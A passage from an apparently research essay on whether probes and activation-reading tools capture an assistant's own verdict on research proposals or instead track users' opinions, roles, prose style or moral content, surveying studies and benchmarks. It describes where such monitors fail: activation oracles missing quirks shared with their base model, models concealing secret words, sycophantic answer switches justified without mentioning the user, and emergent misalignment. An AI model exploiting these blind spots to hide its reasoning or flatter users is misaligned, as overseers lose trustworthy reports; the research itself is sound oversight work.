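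These results are good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings, but they do not show that the model has an undistorted grammar rating internally. Suppose its grammar rating is g + 0.4m, where g is the correct rating and m is the moral value. Fully reversing m would give g − 0.4m, which is just as inaccurate. For the ratings to improve, the reversal must have cancelled only part of the moral influence, perhaps because later layers recovered some of the original information. Removing the direction, by subtracting (d·h)d once, had not reliably changed even the moral ratings.

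The entanglement also appeared in the activations of models not trained as assistants. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary language, where people use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences. People use "promising" more narrowly, but it often appears near other words of praise.

### How a "promising" score could mislead

AI reviewers already show some of these problems in their written scores. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote papers in different styles and gave them to six AI reviewers. More confident wording raised all six reviewers' scores for soundness, significance and evidence. Prose that sounded more like a native speaker's left those scores largely unchanged and only slightly raised clarity scores, in four of the six. A confident tone may therefore be a greater risk than fluent English.

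Other studies also find that AI judges don't fully separate different criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes evidence that they often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in essay marking, where an impression of one quality influences the marks for others. Marks for different qualities can also correlate without a halo effect, since people who argue well often write well too. After a correction for such real differences between the essays, the average correlation across 12 AI judges was 0.264. This figure is hard to interpret because the same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration of the measure and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

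The same overlap in merits could mislead a probe even if the model kept them apart. Suppose each activation has three numbers, for soundness, writing and moral aim, and each number is 1 for a strength and −1 for a weakness. Reviewers label a proposal "promising" exactly when it is sound. In the training data, 80% of sound proposals are well written and 80% have a worthy aim, compared with 20% of unsound ones in each case. The average activation is then (1, 0.6, 0.6) for promising proposals and (−1, −0.6, −0.6) for the rest, so the difference of means is

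w = (2, 1.2, 1.2)

An unsound proposal with good prose and a worthy aim scores −2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 0.4, while a sound one with poor prose and an unworthy aim scores −0.4. The probe therefore ranks the unsound proposal higher, even though the reviewers considered only soundness and the model represented soundness perfectly.

Logistic regression could avoid the error here by using only the first number. It would start to rely on prose and aim if the activations represented soundness less clearly, which seems likely because soundness is harder to judge. Training on proposals in which the three merits vary independently would fix the error in this example, since w would become (2, 0, 0). That training may not be enough if the model's internal estimate of soundness rises with a worthy aim, as Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings rose with moral content.

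### A set of proposals with independent merits

Nobody appears to have tested a probe for "promising" on proposals whose merits vary independently. Drawing on the methods of Cho and colleagues and of Liga and colleagues, researchers could write eight versions of each of 40 proposals, one for each combination of strong or weak soundness, writing and aim.

| Merit | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
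| Soundness | The trial compares the trained model with an untrained copy on questions fixed in advance | The trial has no comparison, and the team picked the questions after seeing the answers |
| Writing | Clear sentences in a logical order | The same facts in clumsy, repetitive sentences |
| Aim | Protecting patients who ask chatbots for medical advice | Helping a company learn which misleading sales claims customers fail to notice |

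The versions should be about the same length, sound equally confident and describe the same team. Separate groups of reviewers could then rate soundness, writing and aim without knowing the purpose of the study. If reviewers also found the clumsy version of a proposal less sound, the researchers would have to rewrite or drop it.

Every version would end with the same sentence, "This approach is promising", and the researchers would record the probe's score, w·h + b, at its last token. The effect of writing quality is the average score of the four well-written versions minus that of the four badly written ones, and they would calculate the other effects the same way. The results would differ depending on what the probe measures.

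| What the probe tracks | Effect of a sounder argument | Effect of better writing | Effect of a worthier aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Rises | None | None |
| Overall worth of the project | Rises for a worthy aim, falls for a harmful one | None | Rises, most of all for sound proposals |
| General goodness | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Moral approval | None | None | Rises |
| Polish | None | Rises | None |

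A project's aim can properly affect whether it is worth funding, so a probe that responds to the aim is not necessarily mistaken. Overall worth and general goodness differ most clearly when a proposal is sound but its aim is harmful. Suppose a sound version has a 60% chance of success and an unsound one 20%, the work costs 10 units, and success is worth 100 units with the worthy aim and −50 with the harmful one. With the worthy aim, the expected value is 50 units for the sound version and 10 for the unsound one. With the harmful aim, it is −40 for the sound version and −20 for the unsound one.

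| | Worthy aim | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 | 0.6 × (−50) − 10 = −40 |
| Unsound | 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 | 0.2 × (−50) − 10 = −20 |

A better method makes the harmful project worse, because the project is more likely to succeed. A probe that tracked overall worth should therefore score the harmful project lower when its method is sound than when it is unsound. A probe that added up good qualities would score the sound version higher.

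The researchers could repeat the test with "This method is likely to work" as the closing sentence. If the team and the technical details stay the same, the aim has no bearing on that claim. Scoring the version that protects patients higher would be like rating a sentence as less grammatical because it describes a crime.

Researchers should also ask the model to rate the soundness, writing and aim of each version. If better writing raised the probe's score but not the model's soundness ratings, the probe would probably be at fault, and training it on all eight versions might correct it. If the soundness ratings rose too, the model's own judgement would be distorted, and better training data for the probe would not fix that. If changing the aim had an effect, reversing the moral direction, as Cho and colleagues did, could then show whether moral information caused it.

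## Whose opinion a probe reads

Suppose Mara tells the research assistant that she finds the honest-report method promising. A probe could give "this alignment approach is promising" a high score for any of three reasons. The assistant may be representing Mara's opinion, which it can do without sharing it. It may recognise the sentence as one that supporters of the method tend to write. Or it may find the method promising itself.

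### Alice's opinion

The label-free method of Burns and colleagues was an early example of this confusion. Its training rule only asks for confident, opposite scores for the two answers to a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any feature that sorts questions into two groups can satisfy this rule. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The quantity that training minimises is then

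(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

A probe that counted letters would therefore get a perfect training score. The proof doesn't show that a probe would learn such a feature in practice, because that depends on what stands out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the label-free probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, randomly set to positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

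This doesn't prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's belief. Each prompt contained her verdict, followed by a candidate answer. If Alice thinks a review is positive, only the answer "positive" repeats her word. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe that detected only whether the two words match would make the same predictions.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem, because Alice never gives her opinion on the text being classified. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt's examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained with the consistency rule gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two simpler label-free methods still mostly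 identified the correct topic, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted that more sophisticated label-free methods would have similar trouble, because a character's beliefs are usually consistent too. The main attraction of these methods is that they need no answer key. For research judgements, that advantage disappears, because without a key nobody can tell whether the probe has learned the assistant's view or Mara's.

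### Keeping track of who believes what

Later researchers deliberately looked for representations of other people's beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, "the pitcher contains oat milk" is true from her point of view but false from an all-knowing reader's. If she sees it, the two points of view agree.

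Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for the all-knowing reader's view and the character's view on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads could detect the reader's view. For the character's view, most did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. On questions about characters with false beliefs, steering the model along one direction raised its accuracy from 33% to 66%, while steering along a random direction left it at 33%. The same steering that helped with false beliefs lowered accuracy on characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

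Zhu and colleagues treat the all-knowing reader's view as the model's own belief. That is reasonable for these stories because the text gives all the facts. A research proposal has no narrator to say whether the method is promising, so the same procedure would have labels for Mara's opinion but not for the assistant's.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated how a model keeps a character's belief separate from reality. In their prompts, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is actually red. They copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another and found two separable mechanisms. What they call a slot holds a colour, and a router, which operates at the question, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. Replacing the slot's contents changed answers about reality almost as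 much as answers about Anna, with 89% to 95% of the effect carrying over, so the slot holds "blue" without recording who believes it.

If models handle verdicts on research in the same way, a probe that read such a slot would detect "promising" without detecting whose verdict it was. This is speculative, because the experiments used short sentences about colours and materials, and each answer was either stated in the text or could be inferred from it. Pairs such as "Mara thinks the approach is promising, but it isn't" and "Mara thinks the approach isn't promising, but it is" could test whether a probe has this problem.

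### Political leaning and agreement

Researchers have also trained probes on political opinions, usually with labels that describe the statement or its author. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines. They trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, because a party can lean left in one area and right in another. Across eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes identified the leaning of new statements with an average accuracy of 0.92 to 0.96 at their best layers.

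Hu and colleagues describe this as detecting the model's "internal stance", but they used the same labels for all eight models and didn't ask any of them whether it agreed with the statements. Suppose a model agrees with 80 of 100 left-leaning statements and 30 of 100 right-leaning ones. A probe that perfectly identified each statement's leaning would predict agreement with 75% accuracy, because it would be right about the 80 left-leaning statements the model accepts and the 70 right-leaning ones it rejects. It would look like a probe for agreement, even though it couldn't distinguish the left-leaning statements the model accepts from those it rejects.

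The difference is clearer in *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), where the label for each tweet is the party of the member of Congress who wrote it. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B predicted the party with an AUROC that rose from 0.67 at layer 5 to 0.89 at layer 13. The prediction is about the tweet's author, so it isn't evidence that the model's own politics change from one tweet to the next.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) measured the models' own answers separately from their probes. They asked seven models whether they agreed with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the request. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. They trained the probes on liberal and conservative texts, and the probe on the best attention head in Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.90 accuracy.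 Steering that model along directions from the same texts moved its English answers towards the intended side with all 11 wordings.

The steering result shows that a direction for political leaning can affect which opinions a model states, but it doesn't show that the probe's score for a statement measures whether the model agrees with it. Pushing every activation towards "conservative text" may just make the model write as a conservative author would. A better test would compare propositions with the same leaning. If a probe scored left-leaning propositions the model accepts higher than left-leaning ones it rejects, it would be tracking more than leaning.

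The same problem could arise with research. A probe trained on reviews by supporters and critics of an approach would probably learn which side a sentence comes from. It could then give Mara's praise a high score even when the assistant had quoted it to disagree with it.

### Scores that reverse during a conversation

Even a probe trained on good factual labels can start to track the role the model is playing during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, and gave the model each question with both answers. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factually right. They found an "ethics" direction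 in a similar way, using ethical questions.

Their main measure is a margin, added up over all the questions:

margin = (score of the right answer) − (score of the wrong answer)

If a probe gives the right answer to a question a score of 2 and the wrong one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1.5, the margin is −2.5 and the probe ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the margins for both factuality and ethics became negative. The directions may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that it had to separate right from wrong answers with or without the instruction.

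The refitted direction still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published dialogue about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written the model's side, though it hadn't. The margin stayed roughly constant for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way.

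| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness dialogue | After the chakra dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

"Accuracy" is a debatable word for the consciousness questions, because philosophers disagree about some of the answers. But the reversal is real whichever answers are right, and the chakra questions are less open to dispute.

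Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects had much weaker effects, presumably because the model narrated them instead of speaking as a character. An extra exchange at the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin only part of the way back towards the correct answers. The preference scores that reversed when Gemma played an evil persona also fit this explanation.

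The study covers few conversations. The effect was clear in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma but almost absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more susceptible. The researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen3-14B, because that model answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation.

### Relevant and irrelevant context

A probe's score ought to change when the model reads relevant evidence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond only to such evidence. They gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet", either alone or after a premise, such as one describing four children playing in water. The premise effect is the change in the probe's score:

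premise effect = score after the premise − score of the hypothesis alone

They then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, neither of which should change the hypothesis's score. They calculated the error by dividing the size of any change by the premise effect. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.4 alone, 0.8 after the relevant premise and 0.5 after an unrelated one. The premise effect is 0.4, and the error is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones often changed their scores too. The errors depended on the layer, model and kind of data.

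Schouten and colleagues also compared texts that label a premise correct with texts that label the same premise incorrect. The hypothesis's score should shift differently in the two cases if the model relies on the label, but should be the same in both if the model relies on its own opinion of the premise. This comparison could help separate an author's opinion from the assistant's. For example, if an author writes in a proposal that the test questions were fair, the assistant's verdict could rest on that claim or on its own assessment of the questions.

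Moving the representation of a premise along the probe's direction also changed the score of the hypothesis. The model therefore probably uses this direction in drawing the inference, so an error in the score may come from the model's reasoning as well as from the probe.

### A change of mind or a change of role

If the assistant's score for "promising" rises after Mara has argued for the method, the assistant may have learned something from her arguments. A probe whose score never changed would be useless for following research. But the rise is a fault if it comes from Mara's enthusiasm or from the assistant slipping into the role of an advocate. The score alone cannot separate these cases, just as it could not show whether an assistant that agreed with a user was flattering them or had been persuaded.

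Researchers could vary the quality of the arguments while keeping their length and tone the same. A report of a larger, successful trial should raise the score more than a page of praise. They could also change the order in which the assistant reads the evidence. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds, one independent result triples the odds that the method works, and another halves them. The final odds are 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.6, whichever result comes first. A score that depends mostly on the last thing the assistant read does not reflect a proper weighing of the evidence.

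A change of role should also be easier to undo. After the assistant has defended the method, researchers could have it argue the opposite side and then ask for its own assessment. If the score follows the assigned side, as in the consciousness argument, it is weak evidence of a settled opinion.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* adds two tests of how firmly a model holds a claim. One tells the model that many experts disagree, and the other asks it a further question whose answer depends on the claim. The researchers applied both to Llama-3.3-70B playing historical figures, using claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. They also tested a version of the model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. For that version, the claims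 covered 13 other categories, from denials of historical atrocities to neutral facts. The change in the truth probe's score is measured on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Change in truth probe | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
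| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on example answers played its characters convincingly but usually gave up their false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It didn't back down from everything. When a claim was true and the character would also have believed it, the model defended it 65% of the time. But behaviour and probe scores didn't always agree. Intensive character training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe scores less than half as much.

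Here, a prompt describing a character barely moved the truth probe, which seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. But the studies used different models, probes and questions, and a description of Darwin differs from a long conversation in which the model has already committed to a position. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same conversations, which would show whether the reversed scores in Gemma occur on claims that the model would defend.

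### Translating activations into text

Someone has to choose a probe's label in advance. Newer tools produce descriptions in words, which could in principle show that Mara likes the method and the assistant does not. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. One part turns an activation into an English description, and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

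A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that reconstructions for three Claude models captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but notes that this figure compares vectors, not claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the difference on 40 conversations. Using the autoencoder's explanations, a monitoring model chose the true account of an activation over an account of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. It chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time when the alternative was a fluent version of that account with one, two or four false claims. Replacing "Mara finds the method promising" with "the assistant finds the method promising" changes just one claim, so these explanations may be least reliable about whose opinion is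 being described.

Activation oracles have a similar weakness. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they often paraphrase the text near an activation, because much of their training is predicting that text. In one test, a model had switched its answer to suit a user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from ordinary reasoning. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the autoencoders' results on several tests, including whether a hint had misled a model, by using activations from several layers and positions. Longer training made some results worse.

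A reader of this kind can also share the blind spots of the model it reads. In *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (August 2026), Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested small OLMo models that had acquired a quirk in separate training, either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. Developers normally build this kind of reader, an activation oracle, from a model without the quirk and use it on a version with the quirk. Fornasiere and colleagues instead built oracles from models that already had a quirk. The next table gives approximate detection rates, which MINT Research read off the post's charts.

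| Quirk to detect | Oracle from a model with no quirk | Oracle from a model with the other quirk | Oracle from a model with the same quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian food | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Submarines | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |

In these tests, each oracle received the difference between the activations of the model under test and those of the model the oracle was built from. If both models have the same quirk, subtraction may cancel part of it and so exaggerate the gap. But the oracle with the same quirk also did worst on raw activations, where all the scores were lower. The same pattern appeared with raw activations from larger Gemma models that each concealed a secret word. When prompts asked for hints, an oracle built from the ordinary model recovered 38.8% of the words, while oracles built from the models that concealed words recovered 21.6% of their own models' words. *When Activation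 Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes the same failure in another secret-word experiment.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in all its training examples. If every activation contains some trace of Italian food and no correct answer mentions it, an oracle that mentions it will only make errors. An assistant that favoured a fashionable research approach in every context might have a similar trace in all its activations, and an oracle built from that assistant would learn to leave it out. The experiments used strong, deliberately trained quirks, so they don't show how well an oracle would detect a mild bias that developed gradually.

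### A verdict after a long research session

An assistant's opinions can shift even when nobody is trying to persuade it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes deliberate persuasion from the information a model gathers during ordinary reading and research, and measures changes in both stated opinions and actions. Suppose the assistant spends a day reading 60 papers on honest reporting, most of them by supporters, and discusses them with Mara. A probe's score for "this approach is promising" rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The earlier score does not necessarily reflect the assistant's honest opinion better than the later one, because the assistant had not yet read the papers.

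Researchers should test the probe at the end of the day on settled claims about the conversation's topic. Testing it on general facts would give little reassurance, because in Gemma those kept their scores while the scores for claims about the topic reversed. If the method reduced deceptive answers from 20% to 5% in the trial, the probe should still score that result above an invented fall to 1%, even though the invented figure makes the method look better. A probe that fails this test should not be used on the verdict. Even if it passes, it might still fail on the claim that the method is "promising", which no record can settle.

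Researchers could also give the papers to a fresh copy of the assistant, without the discussion. If its score also reaches 0.8, Mara's enthusiasm probably did not cause the rise. If it stays near 0.4, either the discussion contained a good argument that the papers lack, or the assistant had taken on Mara's view. Giving the fresh copy her arguments as an unsigned list would help distinguish these explanations. Any slant in the papers would still affect the fresh copy, so researchers should add work by critics of the method and see how far the score falls.

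## Confidence when experts disagree about the answer

Suppose the research assistant writes that it is 70% confident that the honest-report method is promising. Before anyone can check how accurate that confidence is, someone has to decide what counts as the correct answer. If the assistant were instead 70% confident in each of many claims about where cities are, people could look the claims up in an atlas and check whether about 70% were true.

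### Seven experts out of ten

Mara asks ten experts about the method, and seven call it promising. The assistant's confidence could now refer to at least four things.

| What the confidence refers to | Value in the example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert would call the method promising | 0.67 | Ask more experts |
| Most experts in the field would call it promising | 0.89 | Run a large survey |
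| The method will work on stronger models | 0.3 | Try it |
| The assistant itself leans towards "promising" | 0.95 | Ask the assistant many times, in different words |

The first two values come from the survey and the assumption that every level of support in the field was equally likely beforehand. The chance that the next expert agrees is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.67. The chance that support in the whole field is below half equals the chance of getting at least eight heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin, which is 232/2,048 or 0.11, so the chance of a majority in favour is 0.89. The 0.3 is the forecast that Mara and Tom share, and all seven supporters could accept it, because people can call an approach promising while expecting it to fail. The 0.95 is an invented probability that the assistant answers "yes" when asked for its own verdict. A realist would add the chance that the method meets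 the correct standard for "promising", but no survey or trial could check that directly.

A confidence score can be accurate on one of these readings and badly wrong on another. Suppose that 70% of experts support each of 100 proposals, and 20 of the proposals eventually succeed. A score of 0.7 for every proposal is perfectly calibrated as the chance that a random expert supports it. The same score is far too low as the chance that a majority supports it, which is 1 for every proposal, and far too high as the chance of success, which averages 0.2.

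The same holds for a probe. Logistic regression picks the weights that minimise the average of

−(y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p))

where y is the label and p is the probe's output. If the 100 proposals have similar activations and each label is the opinion of one random expert, 70% of the labels are 1, and the average is smallest at p = 0.7. With majority votes as labels, every label is 1 and training pushes p towards 1. With later success as the label, the best output is 0.2. The model's activations are identical in all three cases, so the answer key alone determines what the probe's confidence means.

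### An answer key from researchers' preferences

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built an answer key from the preferences of AI safety researchers. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out questions that could have motivated these proposals, and added some questions of their own. They then had the same model write new proposals and kept three for each of 45 questions.

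Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for the typical output of a language model, to 5, for the work of a full-time safety researcher. The instructions specified much of what people usually leave unstated when they call an idea "promising". For example, the project was for two fellows with a fixed computing budget, and the researchers had to mark down ideas that were already in well-known papers and ignore details that would be easy to fix.

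After scoring alone, the four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and the researchers could then revise their scores. The two pairs never talked to each other, so Baig and colleagues could use one pair's scores to check the other's.

They built the benchmark by comparing two proposals at a time and keeping a comparison only if it met three conditions:

- One researcher had scored both proposals and reported strong confidence about both after the discussion.
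- That researcher's two scores differed by at least 2 points.
- Neither proposal appeared in more than ten comparisons.

The first two conditions left 166 comparisons, and the limit on repeats reduced them to 92, covering 50 proposals. The answer treated as correct for each comparison is the preference of the one confident researcher. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

### Agreement before and after discussion

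The next table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the pair the researcher had not talked to. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement with outsiders rose from 53% to 68%, but this compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident ones after it. Across all judgements, discussion did not increase agreement. It may have made strong confidence more informative, but the rise from 59% to 68% among strongly confident judgements is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 8 points. Two other results give some support for an effect. Averaging the partners' original scores, without using their discussion,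 gave 57% agreement. Also, all seven researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion agreed with outsiders more often in those judgements than in their original ones, though for four of them this rests on two to four comparisons.

Low agreement between individual experts is compatible with a clear majority. If a share s of experts prefers one proposal to another, two random experts agree with probability

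a = s² + (1 − s)²

When seven in ten experts prefer the same proposal, a is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If every comparison split experts in the same proportion, agreement of 53% would correspond to a split of about 62 to 38. The researchers' original scores could therefore contain information about what most of them prefer, even though one researcher's opinion is a weak predictor of another's.

For proposals on the same question, requiring a 2-point gap raised agreement among confident judgements from 68% to 83%, but left only 19 comparisons. On the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77%. They drew each proposal's score from a different researcher and checked which was higher, because for many comparisons no one in the other pair had scored both proposals. They think this method slightly underestimates agreement. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored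 both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A model could match individual experts' answers more than 77% of the time without being better than the experts as a group. If experts split in the same proportion on every comparison, 77% agreement between pairs of experts would mean a split of about 87 to 13. A model that always chose the majority's favourite would then match an individual expert's answer about 87% of the time.

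### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, classify the main reason for each of 129 disagreements.

| Main reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
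| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The reasons for disagreement correspond roughly to the parts of a research judgement, from checkable facts to forecasts and weights. Misreading, confusing text and unfamiliar literature account for 32% of the disagreements, and more careful reading could have settled many of those. New evidence could eventually settle disagreements that come from different expectations. Disagreements about weights, like Mara and Tom's, may remain even when everyone has the same information.

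When seven of ten experts support a proposal, what that share implies depends on why the other three object. If they misread the proposal, support should rise to ten out of ten once they reread it. If they give more weight to a possible harm, support may stay at seven. A probe trained only on the votes would return 0.7 in both cases.

### What 92 comparisons can show

Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to estimate the probability that a particular researcher had preferred one proposal to the other. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of presentation. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%.

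These differences are hard to interpret with only 92 comparisons. A model that guesses has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

so about 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score, about 55 right answers, is at the edge of that range. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would get at least 55 right about half the time. The models were not independent, because they judged the same proposals, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests some real ability. Still, a gap of 5 points between two models, such as 60% against 55%, would reach twice its standard error only with about 780 comparisons.

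The gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is larger, at 17 points, or about two and a half standard errors. But that standard error assumes the comparisons are independent, and four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 comparisons without those proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. This 8-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 9 points, so the benchmark is only weak evidence that the best model was worse than an individual researcher.

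In the main test, the models also predict someone else's opinion, which may differ from their own. When Baig and colleagues instead asked the models which proposal they considered stronger, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed. Chance could explain Opus 5's increase, but researchers using a confidence probe would have to specify which of the two judgements it reads.

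Models and researchers seem to weigh the merits of proposals differently. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each comparison was more important and which was more novel. The models' importance judgments correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own preferences but only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers'. Their novelty judgments correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but, for most models, close to zero with the model's own. Models also gave proposals credit for answering the question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 comparisons between proposals for the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of these five models by 17 points on average.

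A probe trained on the researchers' answers might therefore learn to detect novelty, even if novelty has little effect on the model's own verdicts. Its score would then predict the researchers' answers reasonably well but the model's verdicts poorly.

### Soundness scores from reviewers

Conference reviews offer far more labels, but for a narrower question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately. They kept papers on which confident reviewers largely agreed, labelled those with an average soundness score of at least 3 "high" and those with 2 or less "low", and dropped those in between. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. After further checks, 1,099 proposals remained, 641 high and 458 low.

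The 12 models they tested were far too lenient. On average, they called 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals sound, and recognised 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. In the benchmark, 58% of proposals have the high label. When a model with these average error rates calls a proposal sound, the probability that it has the high label rises only to 63%:

(0.918 × 641) / (0.918 × 641 + 0.740 × 458) = 0.63

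Ho and colleagues then told the models to assume low soundness unless a proposal was clearly strong. The models approved fewer low-soundness proposals, down to 19.9%, but they also approved fewer high-soundness ones, down to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 went from approving three quarters of the high-soundness proposals to approving none.

A yes-or-no verdict that changes this much with the wording of the request is weak evidence of how strongly the model favors one answer. The model might rank the proposals well but put the cut-off between yes and no in the wrong place, as Villuri and colleagues' model did on logic problems. A probe's score, or the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, could show whether this also happens when the model judges soundness.

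The label covers only whether an experiment can test its hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis matters, what the work costs or how likely it is to succeed. It may also reflect information missing from the proposal, because the reviewers had read the full paper with its results. To address this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. On average, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so we cannot tell from these labels how much the experts would have disagreed.

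### What researchers did next

Researchers also express their judgement by what they choose to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature up to the end of 2025 from four research areas, none of which was AI safety. They had the models write more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with the papers that people published in those areas in 2026.

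To compare ideas, they summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged which headings matched between similar documents. Rare matches counted for more, with a weight of

w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. If half the papers find a match for their problem and one in 16 for their research plan, the weights are 1 and 4.

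Human papers covered only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas on this measure, and the models' proposals covered about 18% as much as that. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations more often than their concrete approaches and plans. Because even the human papers overlapped so little, the standard is agreement with a varied community, and no single right answer exists.

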